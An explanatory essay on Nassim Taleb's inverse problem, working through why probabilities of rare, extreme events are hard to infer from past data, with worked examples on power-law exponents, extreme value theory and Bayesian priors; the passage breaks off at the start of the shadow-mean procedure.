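# Taleb's inverse problem: why tail probabilities cannot be read from data

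## The argument and where it applies

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who became a professor of risk engineering at New York University, argues that nobody can read the probability of a rare, very large event from past data. The probability is a property of the process that produces events, and people observe only the events. Working back from the events to the process is an *inverse problem*. Taleb (2007), in the glossary of *The Black Swan*, illustrates it with an ice cube. Predicting how the cube will melt into a puddle is fairly easy, but guessing the cube's shape from the puddle is much harder, because cubes of many shapes leave the same puddle.

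The argument applies to market crashes, wars, epidemics and other phenomena in which one event can outweigh decades of ordinary ones. Taleb has made it since 2001 in drafts, popular books and technical papers. He sometimes makes the stronger claim that no meaningful probability can be obtained, and sometimes the weaker claim that one can be obtained, but with a very large error.

### Basic terms

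A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to every possible outcome of a process. For a fair die, it gives each face one chance in six. A *sample* is a set of recorded outcomes, such as a commuter's travel times over one month. The *tail* is the far end of the distribution, where outcomes are extreme and improbable, such as a four-hour commute. A *tail probability*, written P(X > x), is the probability that the outcome X exceeds a high threshold x. The *generating process*, which Taleb calls the "generator", is the hidden mechanism that produces the data.

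Whether the argument applies depends largely on how fast the tail declines. Body weight is *thin-tailed*. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) adds the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of 1,000 people, and the total weight barely changes. Wealth is *fat-tailed*, meaning that one extreme outcome can dominate the total. Adding Bill Gates to the sample increases total wealth, by Taleb's figure, more than 100,000-fold. That figure is too high for most samples (a thousand people with $100,000 each hold $100 million, and a fortune of $50 billion multiplies this by about 500), but the contrast with weight holds. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) makes the same contrast using two random people. If their combined height is 4.1 metres, the likeliest split is 2.05 metres each, but if their combined wealth is $36 million, the likeliest split is about $35,999,000 and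 $1,000.

The standard thin-tailed distribution is the Gaussian, or bell curve. It is defined by two numbers: the mean, which is the long-run average, and the standard deviation (or sigma), which measures the usual spread around the mean. An outcome exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations with probability 0.00135, and by more than six with a probability of about one in a billion, so doubling the distance divides the probability by more than a million. The usual fat-tailed form is the *power law*, in which P(X > x) = Kx^(−α) above some threshold, where K is a constant. The *tail exponent* α determines how fast the probability falls as x grows, and a lower α means a fatter tail. With α = 2, doubling x divides the probability by four, however far x is above the threshold.

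Fat tails make extreme deviations far larger without making moderate ones more common. In a Gaussian, 68 percent of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the mean. When Taleb fattens the tails to imitate financial markets, the share rises to between 75 and 95 percent, so most days are quieter than a Gaussian implies.

### The argument in steps

Taleb and Pilpel (2004) set out the argument at length in *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution*, a working paper they first drafted in 2001. The argument's premises are as follows.

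1. Calculating a risk requires a probability distribution.
2. Nobody observes the distribution. One observes outcomes and has to infer the distribution from them.
3. The inference needs an assumption about the kind of distribution (Gaussian, say) before the data can supply its mean and standard deviation.
4. The data do not settle the kind. A process that is calm except for rare jumps yields, until the first jump, the same sort of record as a process that never jumps.
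5. If rare jumps are possible, they may account for most of the mean and most of the spread, so a record without them is no guide to either.
6. In finance and economics, nothing that people know independently of the data rules such jumps out.
7. Therefore people who manage financial risks cannot attach a meaningful probability to a catastrophic event.

The second and third premises produce a regress. If the distribution is Gaussian, a modest number of observations is enough to estimate it. If it is fat-tailed, far more are needed, possibly more than anyone will ever have. Judging whether the data suffice therefore requires knowing the distribution, which in turn requires sufficient data.

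The regress is not complete, because an extreme observation can refute the Gaussian even though no run of ordinary observations can confirm it. Taleb and Pilpel discuss Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 and whose partners explained the loss as a ten-sigma event. A Gaussian gives such an event a probability of about one in 10^23. It is far more believable that the partners had the wrong distribution. That is *model error*, which means choosing the wrong kind of distribution, as distinct from having bad luck within the right one. The regress is therefore a problem for records that look calm, which are the records people use to support claims of safety.

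### Four hidden processes

To show how much depends on the kind of process, Taleb and Pilpel imagine a person who runs a random-number program behind a veil and gives an observer, John, only the results. John has to estimate the mean. They consider four programs in turn.

One program rolls a die. John knows that every outcome lies between 1 and 6, so the mean does too, and the typical error in the average of n rolls is at most 5/√n (a deliberately generous limit). That is 0.5 after 100 rolls and 0.05 after 10,000. If the die also had a one-in-a-million chance of landing on 1,000,000, its mean would be almost 1 higher, but John would almost certainly not see that outcome in a short run. He can rule out such a die because he knows that no roll exceeds 6.

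A Gaussian program's outputs have no bound, but the extremes are so improbable that they hardly contribute to the mean. Of the outputs more than two standard deviations above the mean, 94 percent are less than three standard deviations above it. John gets a good estimate quickly, whether or not he has seen an extreme value.

The next program usually draws from an ordinary Gaussian but, with a small probability p, draws from a second Gaussian whose mean and spread are vastly larger. If no jump has occurred so far, John can still learn something about p, since a large p would probably have produced one. A rule that Taleb and Pilpel take from the philosopher Isaac Levi lets him reject values of p above 1 − q^(1/n), where n is the number of observations and q measures his readiness to risk error in exchange for information. With q = 0.05 and 1,000 observations without a jump, that limit is about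 0.003. But he has learned nothing about the size of the jumps, and even if p is small, jumps that average 1,000,000/p would add a million to the mean. Taleb and Pilpel therefore advise him to suspend judgment about the mean.

This result holds only if jumps have no maximum size. If John knew that no jump could exceed 1,000 units, the same calm record would limit the jumps' contribution to the mean to at most about 3 units.

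The last program has no stable moments (the mean, the spread and their higher-order relatives), so John's running average never settles. Taleb and Pilpel describe it both as a process that keeps changing unpredictably and as a fixed power law with α below 1, whose tail is so fat that the mean is infinite. They treat these descriptions as equivalent, but if the process keeps changing, old data may have no bearing on the next outcome. A fixed power law has definite tail probabilities even without a finite mean, and a large sample gives fair estimates of them for thresholds within the sample's range. For a fixed power law, then, Taleb and Pilpel are wrong to infer that someone who cannot know the moments cannot know the probabilities either.

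John is worse off when nobody tells him which program is running, because he cannot tell the program with jumps from the plain Gaussian until the first jump. Taleb's best-known illustration is the turkey in *The Fourth Quadrant*. A farmer feeds a turkey for 1,000 days, and each day adds to the statistical evidence that people care about its welfare. That evidence is strongest the day before the butcher comes, on day 1,001. Taleb also describes a friend who bought a package of subprime mortgage loans, reasoning that 30 years of history showed the trade to be safe.

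Taleb and Pilpel limit their argument to cases that meet four assumptions: a random process produces the outcomes, it will go on doing so, John has no evidence about it except its past outcomes, and it may be any of the four kinds. Background knowledge can overturn the last two. A million coin tosses do not by themselves rule out that the coin will explode like a nuclear bomb on the next toss, but physics does. Taleb and Pilpel treat physical systems in general as benign because physics limits the energy in them, whereas a trader who sells options may face unlimited losses. This overstates the safety of physical systems, because a limit helps only if it is low enough to rule out the outcomes people fear. Taleb's own 2007 glossary lists earthquakes among the events whose properties nobody can calculate precisely.

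### Induction and Black Swans

The exploding coin is an example of an older problem. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that no number of past observations can prove that the future will resemble them. His argument applies equally to dice, sunrises and bank losses. Taleb makes a narrower claim, which assumes that the process generating the data stays the same. Even then, we cannot infer the tail from the data for some kinds of process, though we can for others.

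Taleb does not always distinguish the inverse problem from the problem of induction. In *The Hard Problem*, a talk at Harvard, Taleb (2010) identified the difficulty with "the classical problem of induction". But in a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he warns readers not to confuse the difficulty with the logical problem that philosophers discuss. The footnote describes the problem better, since an argument against all induction would give as much reason to distrust a casino's risk model as a bank's.

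In the prologue, Taleb defines a Black Swan as an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explicable once it has happened. Whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer. The turkey's last day does not surprise the butcher, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 did not surprise the attackers. The inverse problem, by contrast, is a difficulty of inference that exists whether or not anything surprising ever occurs. A fat tail is also not enough to make an event a Black Swan, because someone who already uses a power law may expect market crashes without being able to calculate them precisely. Taleb calls such events grey swans.

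### A strong claim and a weak one

Taleb and Pilpel draw the strong conclusion that no amount of information about a market's past lets anyone limit their ignorance by "assigning meaningful probabilities" to a catastrophe. They write that all one can honestly say beforehand is that "it might happen". They connect this to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where one can know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where one cannot.

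The weak claim is that small probabilities can be estimated, but with very large errors. In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, a 2008 draft of a paper published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2009, Taleb writes that "small probabilities are difficult to estimate empirically" and that their error rate is higher than the rate for frequent events. The errors are large partly because small mistakes about α have large effects far out in the tail. Taleb makes both the weak and the strong claim within a few paragraphs of the Harvard talk, telling the audience that the error in a small probability is very high and that "we know absolutely nothing" about very consequential events.

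The strong and weak claims have different implications for safety margins. Suppose that a fund will tolerate one chance in a million of bankruptcy and, to be careful, makes only trades whose calculated chance of causing it is one in a trillion. Taleb and Pilpel call this margin worthless because the one-in-a-trillion figure has no basis. Under the weak claim, the margin may be adequate, depending on whether the calculation is wrong by more than a factor of a million, and evidence can bear on that. The strong claim also comes from a rough 2004 version that Taleb and Pilpel never meant to submit to a journal and that still contains their working notes. In one note, signed "P.", the writer doubts that waiting for the black swan and making sure to survive it is really the "only recourse".

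### The four-quadrant map

Neither claim rules out every use of statistics. *The Fourth Quadrant* sorts decisions by whether the variable has thin or fat tails and whether the payoff is simple or open-ended. A payoff is simple when it depends only on whether an event occurs, as in a bet on an election, and open-ended when it also depends on the event's size. In the Harvard talk, a medical test on an individual is a simple case and the number of people an epidemic affects is an open-ended one.

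| | Simple payoff | Open-ended payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | Safe: one casino bet | Mostly safe: a casino's total winnings |
| **Fat tails** | Safe: a small bet on whether a war breaks out | Dangerous: the losses of a bank that trades with borrowed money |

The essay and the later paper number the map's top-right and bottom-left cells in opposite order, so naming them by content is clearer. Taleb treats variables of unknown type as fat-tailed because he considers mistaking a fat tail for a thin one both easier and more harmful than the reverse. The map therefore gives people facing the regress a rule of caution, but it does not solve the regress.

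Combining fat tails with simple payoffs is safe only while the stakes are small. Taleb uses Russian roulette, which also has a yes-or-no outcome, to show that a 5 percent error rate can be acceptable for a medicine without side effects but foolish in a game with a loaded gun.

The advice for the dangerous cell is to get out of it. An investor cannot change the distribution of market losses but can change the *exposure*, meaning what the investor gains or loses from each outcome. The expected payoff of a decision is the sum of each outcome's probability times its payoff. If the loss stops growing at some floor, the expected payoff still depends on how often outcomes pass the floor, but not on how far past it they go. Suppose an investor with $100,000 keeps $90,000 in Treasury bills and puts $10,000 into speculative shares. As long as the government pays its debts, the investor can lose at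 most $10,000, whatever the tail of the share price distribution looks like.

Insurance, less borrowing and idle capital work in a similar way. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs experienced 24 times its average daily transaction volume, and Taleb asks whether 29 times would have brought down the system. Spare capacity protects a firm that doesn't know how much volume it can withstand. The advice applies only to harmful exposures. A biotechnology company, whose surprises are mostly good, has reason to leave its possible gains uncapped. Caps can also fail when losses accumulate, because an insurer that limits each claim may still face an enormous total when many claims arrive together.

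### Briggs's objection

The statistician William Briggs (2008), in *The limits of statistics*, objected that the map mixes two separate things. The probability of an event does not depend on what follows from it, and a discipline called decision analysis already exists to combine the two. Briggs called this a minor criticism. As a statement about probability it is right in most cases, since buying flood insurance does not change the chance of a flood. (It fails where people act on the consequences they foresee. As the prologue to *The Black Swan* points out, anyone who had taken the threat seriously on September 10, 2001 would have had the cockpit doors locked.)

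*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* treats a probability as an input to calculating a payoff, and as an end product only in explicit bets. The payoff can't be calculated by multiplying the probability of a crash by the loss in a typical crash, because under fat tails no crash is typical. *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* gives figures for 43 economic variables, with price moves measured in units of the average deviation. Moves larger than 5 units averaged 6.5, moves larger than 10 averaged 13.9, and the six moves larger than 20 averaged 35.9. In a Gaussian, by contrast, outcomes beyond six standard deviations average barely more than six. So a bank may be right that it has a 99 percent chance of losing no more than $1 million, but not know whether it would lose $10 million or $100 million in the remaining 1 percent of cases.

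This defends the map as a guide to where an error in a probability has serious consequences, but not to where the error is largest, which depends on the process and the data rather than on anyone's payoff. Briggs's separation also exposes a weakness in the strong claim. Limiting exposure costs money, in premiums, lost returns and idle capital. Outside the ruinous cases for which Taleb invokes a precautionary principle, whether a protection is worth its price depends on the rough probability of the disaster. Someone who holds that no meaningful probability exists can therefore recommend protection but cannot say how much to buy. Accepting only the weak claim leaves a wide range of probabilities to weigh against the price, which is sometimes enough to decide. For example, insurance is worth buying if it would be worth its price even at the lowest probability in the range.

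## How different processes can fit the same data

A numerical example of the Gaussian with rare jumps, the third of Taleb and Pilpel's hidden programs, shows how little an observer can learn from a calm record. Process A draws every outcome from a standard normal distribution, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Process B does the same with probability 0.999, but with probability 0.001 it enters a rare regime and draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. An observer sees 1,000 outcomes, all between −4 and 4, and wants to know which process produced them.

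B has about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of staying out of its rare regime for 1,000 draws, and when it does, it behaves exactly like A. The calm record is therefore only about 2.7 times (1/0.37) as probable under A as under B, which is weak evidence for A. Two heads in a row are stronger evidence that a coin has two heads, since they are four times as probable with such a coin as with a fair one.

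Yet the two processes give very different probabilities that the next draw exceeds 10. Under A, the probability is about 10^(−23). Under B, the draw has to come from the rare regime and then land above 10, which is only a tenth of that regime's standard deviation, so the probability is about 5 × 10^(−4), or one in 2,200. B's variance (the square of its standard deviation) is 11, with 10 of that from the rare regime, but the variance of the calm sample is only about 1.

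More data would help rule out B. After 10,000 calm draws, the record would be about 22,000 times as probable under A as under B. But it would be only about 2.7 times as probable under A as under a process that enters its rare regime once in 10,000 draws, the same ratio as for B before. For any long record of n calm draws, the record is only about 2.7 times as probable under A as under a process with jump probability 1/n.

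A calm record limits how often jumps occur but never rules them out. If jumps go up and down equally often, John's limit of 0.003 on the jump probability also limits P(X > 10) to about 0.0015. That probability could then be anywhere from 10^(−23) to 0.0015. This fits the weak claim better than the strong one, because the upper end of the range comes from the data. John learned nothing about the size of the jumps, because the ratio would still be 2.7 to 1 if the rare regime had a standard deviation of a million.

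### One outcome against a thousand

Suppose the next draw is 10. That outcome is about 5 × 10^16 times as probable under B as under A, so it outweighs the evidence from the thousand calm draws before it. A fat-tailed process can look thin-tailed for years, but a thin-tailed one almost never produces the outcome that would make it look fat-tailed. Taleb calls this asymmetry the masquerade problem and compares it to the way a criminal can pass for an honest person more easily than an honest person can pass for a criminal.

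Taleb calculates the asymmetry for the "ten-sigma event" at Long-Term Capital Management. He considers two possible distributions, a Gaussian and a power law with α = 2. Under the power law, an outcome beyond ten standard deviations has a probability of 1 in 203. Someone who was 99.9999 percent sure of the Gaussian before the event should afterwards give the Gaussian a probability of about 2 in 10^15, and only someone who had been completely certain could still believe in it.

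From this Taleb derives a rule of thumb, to reject the Gaussian after any event beyond four or five standard deviations. Four is too low a threshold for a long record, because a Gaussian produces a move of at least that size, up or down, about once in 16,000 draws. Taleb's series for the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has about 17,000 days, so a Gaussian would be expected to produce about one such move in it.

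A huge outcome refutes the thin-tailed model but doesn't identify the right replacement. After the draw of 10, the observer could keep the Gaussian and add jumps of about that size, or switch to a power law. Both would fit the record, but they would again give different probabilities for outcomes of 100 or 1,000. Taleb recalls that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot disliked models with added jumps because anyone can fit the jumps once they have happened.

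The stock market crash of October 19, 1987 shows the same difficulty in real data. The S&P 500's daily moves look like a power law if that day is included, but Taleb concedes that a lognormal might do if it is left out. A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm is Gaussian, and its tail eventually falls faster than any power law's. The choice between the two families therefore depends largely on one day in half a century, even though they differ more and more for larger moves.

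### Knowing the family is not enough

Suppose the observer knows that the tail is a power law but not its exponent α. The standard method is to take the natural logarithm of x/L for each of the k observations x above a threshold L, then divide k by the sum of these logarithms. This works because the logarithms have a mean of 1/α. Their standard deviation is also 1/α, so the average of k of them has a typical relative error of 1/√k. The estimate of α has about the same relative error, so its standard error is about α/√k.

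*Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting* (2023) gives the same formula and recommends at least 400α² observations for an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. With α = 2.5, that means 2,500 observations, all of them in the tail. Records of wars or crashes rarely contain so many. With 50 observations, the standard error is 0.35 and the 95 percent range for α runs from about 1.8 to 3.2. The table shows how this range affects the probability that an event above the threshold also exceeds a given multiple of it.

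| Multiple of the threshold | Upper end of range (α ≈ 3.2) | Estimate (α = 2.5) | Lower end of range (α ≈ 1.8) | Highest ÷ lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 64 | 24 |
| 100 | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,100 | about 600 |

The uncertainty hardly matters near the threshold, but at 100 times the threshold, the highest probability is about 600 times the lowest. Reducing that ratio to ten would take about 380 tail observations.

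These figures are optimistic because they assume that the observer knows where the power law begins. The usual method, the Hill estimator, requires choosing how many of the largest observations to treat as the tail. *A new tool to derive simultaneously exponent and extremes of power-law distributions* (2023) identifies this choice as the method's main limitation. Including too many observations biases the estimate with ordinary values from outside the tail, while including too few makes it vary widely from sample to sample.

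*Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012) adds that for one family of fat-tailed distributions, Hill's estimator tends to overestimate α when the true value is close to 2 and the sample is not very large, which makes the tail look thinner than it is. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) treats whether the data follow a power law at all as a separate and equally important problem.

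In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb calls it a "happy result" that a good estimate of α does not need a large sample. In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, he calls the effect of small changes in α "monstrous". The two statements are compatible because the 14 percent error that 50 observations give is respectable for α itself, and it becomes a 600-fold range only when α is used as an exponent far from the threshold.

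### The 2009 study of market data

*Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* is Taleb's main attempt to show that these difficulties arise in practice. He collected daily prices for share indices, currencies, metals, interest rates and farm commodities, which by his estimate covered about 98 percent of the volume traded in such markets. The draft mentions 38 variables in the text but lists 43 in its table, with records spanning 16 to 56 years.

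For each variable, Taleb raised every daily price change to the fourth power and calculated the largest one's share of the total. The average of these fourth powers is the *fourth moment*, and a scaled version of it, called kurtosis, is used to measure how fat a distribution's tails are. In a Gaussian sample of 10,000 days, the largest day should account for less than 1 percent of the total. For the S&P 500 the share was 79 percent over 56 years, and for silver it was 94 percent over 46 years. Leaving out the 1987 crash would reduce the S&P 500's kurtosis from 38 to less than 10 (a Gaussian has 3).

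The S&P 500 and silver are extreme cases. A single day accounted for more than half of the total for 7 of the 43 variables. The median share was 12 percent, and for wheat and 30-year bonds it was 2 percent. Even 12 percent is far more than a Gaussian would produce, so the study is strong evidence that market changes have fat tails and that kurtosis is a poor measure of them.

A power law has definite tail probabilities even when its fourth moment is infinite and its measured kurtosis never settles. The instability of the fourth moment therefore does not show that tail probabilities are unknowable. Nor does it establish Taleb's stronger conclusion, in the abstract of the published version, that the role of tail events cannot be computed.

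Taleb estimated α more than 40,000 times, from different samples of different variables, and reports a mean absolute error above 1, which is more than the difference between α = 2 and α = 3. A smaller change in α multiplied the expected loss beyond a given level by more than ten. For a power law that starts at 1, the expected loss in excess of m is m^(1−α)/(α − 1). With m = 10, this is 0.005 when α is 3 and 0.1 when α is 2, which is 20 times as much.

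By the formula α/√k, chance alone would produce Taleb's average error of 1 around α = 3 only if each sample contained about six independent tail observations. Either many of his samples were tiny, or large moves came in clusters that carried little independent information, or α differs from one market to another. Taleb says that the variation between individual variables is large. If some of the scatter reflects real differences between markets, an analyst with a long record of one market may estimate its α more accurately than Taleb's average error suggests.

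Taleb also tested whether price changes over longer periods have thinner tails, as they would if the sum of many daily changes were close to Gaussian. He concludes that they do not, but the figures in his table are mixed. Gold's kurtosis rises from 11.9 for daily changes to 16.6 for 66-day changes, while the S&P 500's falls from 38.2 to 5.1. He explains such falls by arguing that kurtosis tends to drop in small samples and then jumps at the next large move. That is plausible, since 56 years contain only about 200 periods of 66 days, but it also means that the falling figures are not evidence for or against his conclusion.

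### The exchange with statisticians

Statisticians had debated *The Black Swan* two years earlier in the journal *The American Statistician*. The history-of-mathematics site MacTutor reprints parts of the exchange in *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*. Robert Lund agreed that extremes often matter more than averages. He took up Taleb's example of a casino whose worst losses had nothing to do with gambling (one followed the kidnapping of the owner's daughter) and asked what the model described and what the data represented. The gambling model isn't at fault, since nobody built it to predict kidnappings, but the casino's owner needs to know the chance of ruin from any cause, which the model doesn't give.

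Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, the journal's editors, recommended the book but accused Taleb of judging all statisticians by a small and biased sample. Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, thought Taleb was "maybe 20 percent wrong" and ignorant of entire subfields of statistics. Taleb replied that his criticism covered only a narrow set of circumstances, and he praised the success of statistics in gambling theory, measurement and physics.

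Brown's complaint is the most relevant to the inverse problem, because some subfields of statistics deal with outliers and extremes. *Robust statistics* limits the influence of outliers, so that one extreme observation does not distort an estimate. Taleb answers that such methods discard the information that matters here. An analyst who gives the 1987 crash little weight gets a stable description of ordinary days but learns almost nothing about crashes.

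*Changing-volatility models*, such as GARCH, let the size of typical price changes vary over time, so that a turbulent day raises the turbulence expected the next day. Taleb objects that they use squared price changes. The reliability of an average of squares depends on the fourth moment, and a single day accounted for 79 percent of the S&P 500's fourth moment. The objection is sound but limited. When Taleb later shuffled the S&P 500's daily changes into random order, the kurtosis of the longer-period changes did converge, and he attributed the persistence of fat tails over longer periods to volatility clustering. These models describe that clustering, so they have part of the mechanism right even if they measure it badly.

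### What extreme value theory guarantees

*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that fits standard forms to the largest observations, offers a more direct response. Under its first main theorem, if the suitably rescaled maximum of n independent draws from a fixed distribution approaches a limiting distribution as n grows, that limit belongs to one of three types. One arises from tails that end at a finite value, one from power-law tails, and one from unbounded tails that fall roughly exponentially or faster, such as the Gaussian's.

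A second theorem covers all observations above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the amount y by which an observation exceeds u follows, in the limit, the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. For a power law, ξ = 1/α, and for a Gaussian, ξ = 0, where the formula becomes an exponential. Because nearly all the usual families lead to this same formula, the observer no longer has to choose among them, and the only unknowns are σ and ξ.

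However, the guarantee holds only in the limit, and no theorem specifies how high the threshold must be for a particular process. Processes A and B both have ξ = 0, since each tail is ultimately Gaussian. But B's excesses take on their final form only at thresholds far beyond 10, where a calm record contains no observations. An analyst who applied the method to 1,000 calm draws would set the threshold at about 2, fit the tail of A, and be wrong about B by a factor of more than 10^19.

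Even for a process with a single, stable kind of tail, an analyst using extreme value theory has to estimate ξ. In a footnote to *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb objects that this leaves the errors as large as before, and that the theory "failed completely" in the crisis of 2008–2009. The first point is correct, since ξ is just 1/α. His later *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* is much more favorable to the theory, recommending it for policy on fat-tailed risks and calling it a rigorous way to extrapolate past the largest observation.

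Taleb also checks whether the theory's assumption of independence is reasonable for the S&P 500. A series of 17,000 independent draws should produce about 10 records. The index set 9 records for its worst daily loss and 16 for its best daily gain. He concludes that one can apply the theory to the losses but not safely to the gains. The asymmetry he describes elsewhere applies to his test of the losses, because a normal number of records does not confirm independence, even though it fails to refute it.

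### Whether a prior solves the problem

Bayesian statisticians assign each hypothesis a probability, called a *prior*, before seeing the data, and then update it. Two Bayesians, Dennis Lindley and Christian Robert, wrote critical reviews of *The Black Swan*. Andrew Gelman, also a Bayesian, discusses both in a blog post, *Dennis Lindley's and Christian Robert's reviews of The Black Swan*.

The method gives the observer of A and B a definite answer. The observer multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of 2.7 to 1, then averages the two processes' predictions.

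| Prior probability of B | Probability of B after 1,000 calm draws | Probability that the next draw exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 27 percent | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 percent | 0.37 percent | 1 in 590,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 6 billion |

The answers differ by a factor of more than 700,000, and almost all of the difference comes from the priors. The thousand observations reduced each prior by less than two-thirds. Using a prior therefore means choosing the odds between distributions instead of choosing a distribution. Taleb gives Bayesians this reply in a section called "Bayesian Schmayesian", where he argues that no technique can create information the observer lacks. He accepts Bayesian methods for estimating α when the observer has a clear idea of its likely range.

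Gelman considers the probability that a model is true close to meaningless, because no model in his field is ever true. He prefers to look for features of the data that a fitted model would be very unlikely to produce, and he likes Robert's description of a black swan as a "model shift", the moment when such a discovery forces a change of model. Checking for such features is good practice, but it cannot help before the first jump, because a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 calm draws from B would pass every check.

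Moving the problem to the prior can still be useful, because evidence from outside the record can inform the prior. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 calm days of data from a new market and knows that Taleb found fat tails in all 43 of the variables he examined. Given that finding, a prior of one in a million for a process like B is indefensible, and a prior like the one in the table's first row is much more reasonable. This reasoning assumes that the new market resembles the old ones, which is debatable, but people can use evidence to argue for or against it.

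Taleb reasons in much the same way. He writes that discussing tail events requires a "meta-probability distribution", meaning probabilities that a variable belongs to one distribution or another, which is a prior. He also treats unknown variables as power laws, which works like a prior that puts nearly all its weight on fat tails. He says that one can use power laws to guard against the turkey's mistake without believing that the real process follows one. A Bayesian would object that this mixes the probability of an event with the harm from misjudging it, and would keep the two separate until making a decision.

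Adopting a power law by default, with a range for α, gives a range of probabilities for every threshold. In a later essay for Edge, *How Fat Are the Fat Tails?*, Taleb insists that nobody will ever determine how fat the tails of economic variables are, but he allows that one can tell when a remote event is underpriced without assigning it an exact value. A price can be too low only in relation to some minimum probability, so Taleb gives up the strong claim by allowing this.

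## Why small samples miss rare events

A small sample usually contains too few rare events, even when the observer knows the kind of process and only has to count. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1/1,000 and n = 500, this is about 61 percent. About 30 percent of samples contain the event once, and 9 percent contain it more than once.

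An observer who estimates p by the observed frequency therefore gets zero in 61 percent of samples, twice the true value in 30 percent, and at least four times the true value in the rest. These estimates average exactly 1/1,000, so small samples underrepresent rare events only in the sense that the frequency is too low in most samples. This holds for samples of fewer than about 0.69/p trials, or 693 here. In 800 trials, the event has a 55 percent chance of occurring at least once, and even one occurrence makes the frequency too high.

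For a rare event with probability p, the typical error of the observed frequency over n trials, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of events. With 500 days of data on a one-in-a-thousand event, np is 0.5 and the error is about 140 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent takes 100 expected events, or 100,000 days. Because the error depends only on np, it is also about 140 percent for a million days of data on a one-in-two-million event.

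After 1,000 calm observations, John's upper limit on the jump probability is 0.003. This is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of observations. For large n, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 500 observations without a jump, the limit is 0.006, six times the true value in the example.

These formulas assume that trials are independent and that p stays constant. If calm and turbulent spells each last about ten days, 500 days may provide only as much information as 50 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to 0.06.

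### The share of the mean beyond the record

When the size of events matters as well as their frequency, one event missing from the sample can outweigh everything in it. For a power law with minimum value L and tail exponent α above 1, the mean is αL/(α − 1), and outcomes larger than x contribute a share (x/L)^(1−α) of it. Since P(X > x) = (x/L)^(−α), this share equals P(X > x)^(1−1/α).

Now let x be the largest of n observations. On average, the probability of exceeding it is about 1/n, so the share of the mean that lies beyond it is roughly n^(−(1−1/α)). Averaging over all the places where the largest observation might fall gives a slightly lower figure:

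expected hidden share ≈ Γ(2 − 1/α) × n^(−(1 − 1/α))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. In this formula it lies between 0.88 and 1.

| Tail exponent | Hidden share, 100 observations | Hidden share, 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.2 | 43 percent | 20 percent |
| α = 1.5 | 19 percent | 4 percent |
| α = 2 | 9 percent | 0.9 percent |

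With α = 1.2, collecting a hundred times as much data only halves the hidden share. As with counting, the sample average is still right on average, because most samples give a result that is too low, but a few contain an enormous outcome and give one that is too high. The average of 100 observations is therefore not always 43 percent too low.

Taleb recommends estimating α first and then calculating the mean from the formula αL/(α − 1). In his simulations with α = 1.2, this fitted mean was more reliable than the sample average. Every observation above L helps to estimate α, whereas the sample average depends mostly on the few largest. But the fitted mean depends on the assumption that the power law continues beyond the data, and when α is close to 1, small errors in α cause large errors in the mean. With 100 observations and a true α of 1.2, the standard error of α is 0.12. The true mean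 is 6L, but an estimate of α one standard error too low gives a mean of 13.5L, and one standard error too high gives 4.1L.

### Averaging over an uncertain exponent

Using a single best estimate of α also makes remote events look too improbable, even if the estimate is right on average. Suppose that exceeding a threshold has probability 0.01. With α = 2.5, the chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold is 0.01 × 100^(−2.5), or 10^(−7). If α is equally likely to be 2 or 3, the chance is either 10^(−6) or 10^(−8), which averages about 5 × 10^(−7). The average α is still 2.5, but the probability is about five times as high, because the fatter tail (α = 2) adds far more probability than the thinner one (α = 3) removes.

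Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, makes this argument with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is uncertain. If the standard deviation is 1.5, an outcome above 6 is a four-sigma event. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, that outcome becomes about seven times as probable. The estimate of the error may be wrong too, and so may the estimate of that second error. With five such layers of error, each 10 percent in either direction, an outcome beyond five standard deviations becomes 146 times as probable.

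If the relative error never shrinks from one layer to the next, the variance grows without limit and the tail comes to resemble a power law. If the error starts at 20 percent and shrinks by a tenth at each layer, the variance rises by less than 30 percent across all layers. Taleb thinks forecasts belong in the first case unless the forecaster states a reason to stop adding layers. No data support or contradict this assumption about ignorance.

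The direction of the correction is certain, but its size depends on how uncertain α is. If α is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3.5, which still averages 2.5, the probability in the earlier example is 5 × 10^(−6), ten times higher than with 2 and 3. The correction does not make the event more frequent. Taleb denies believing that the event is more probable, and says that uncertainty raises the expected payoff from betting on it.

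### How the shadow mean works

A power law with α of 1 or less has an infinite mean. This cannot be right for deaths, because no war or epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo, a specialist in applied probability, devised the shadow mean to estimate the mean in such cases.

1. Choose a smallest death toll L and a largest possible one H, normally the world population.
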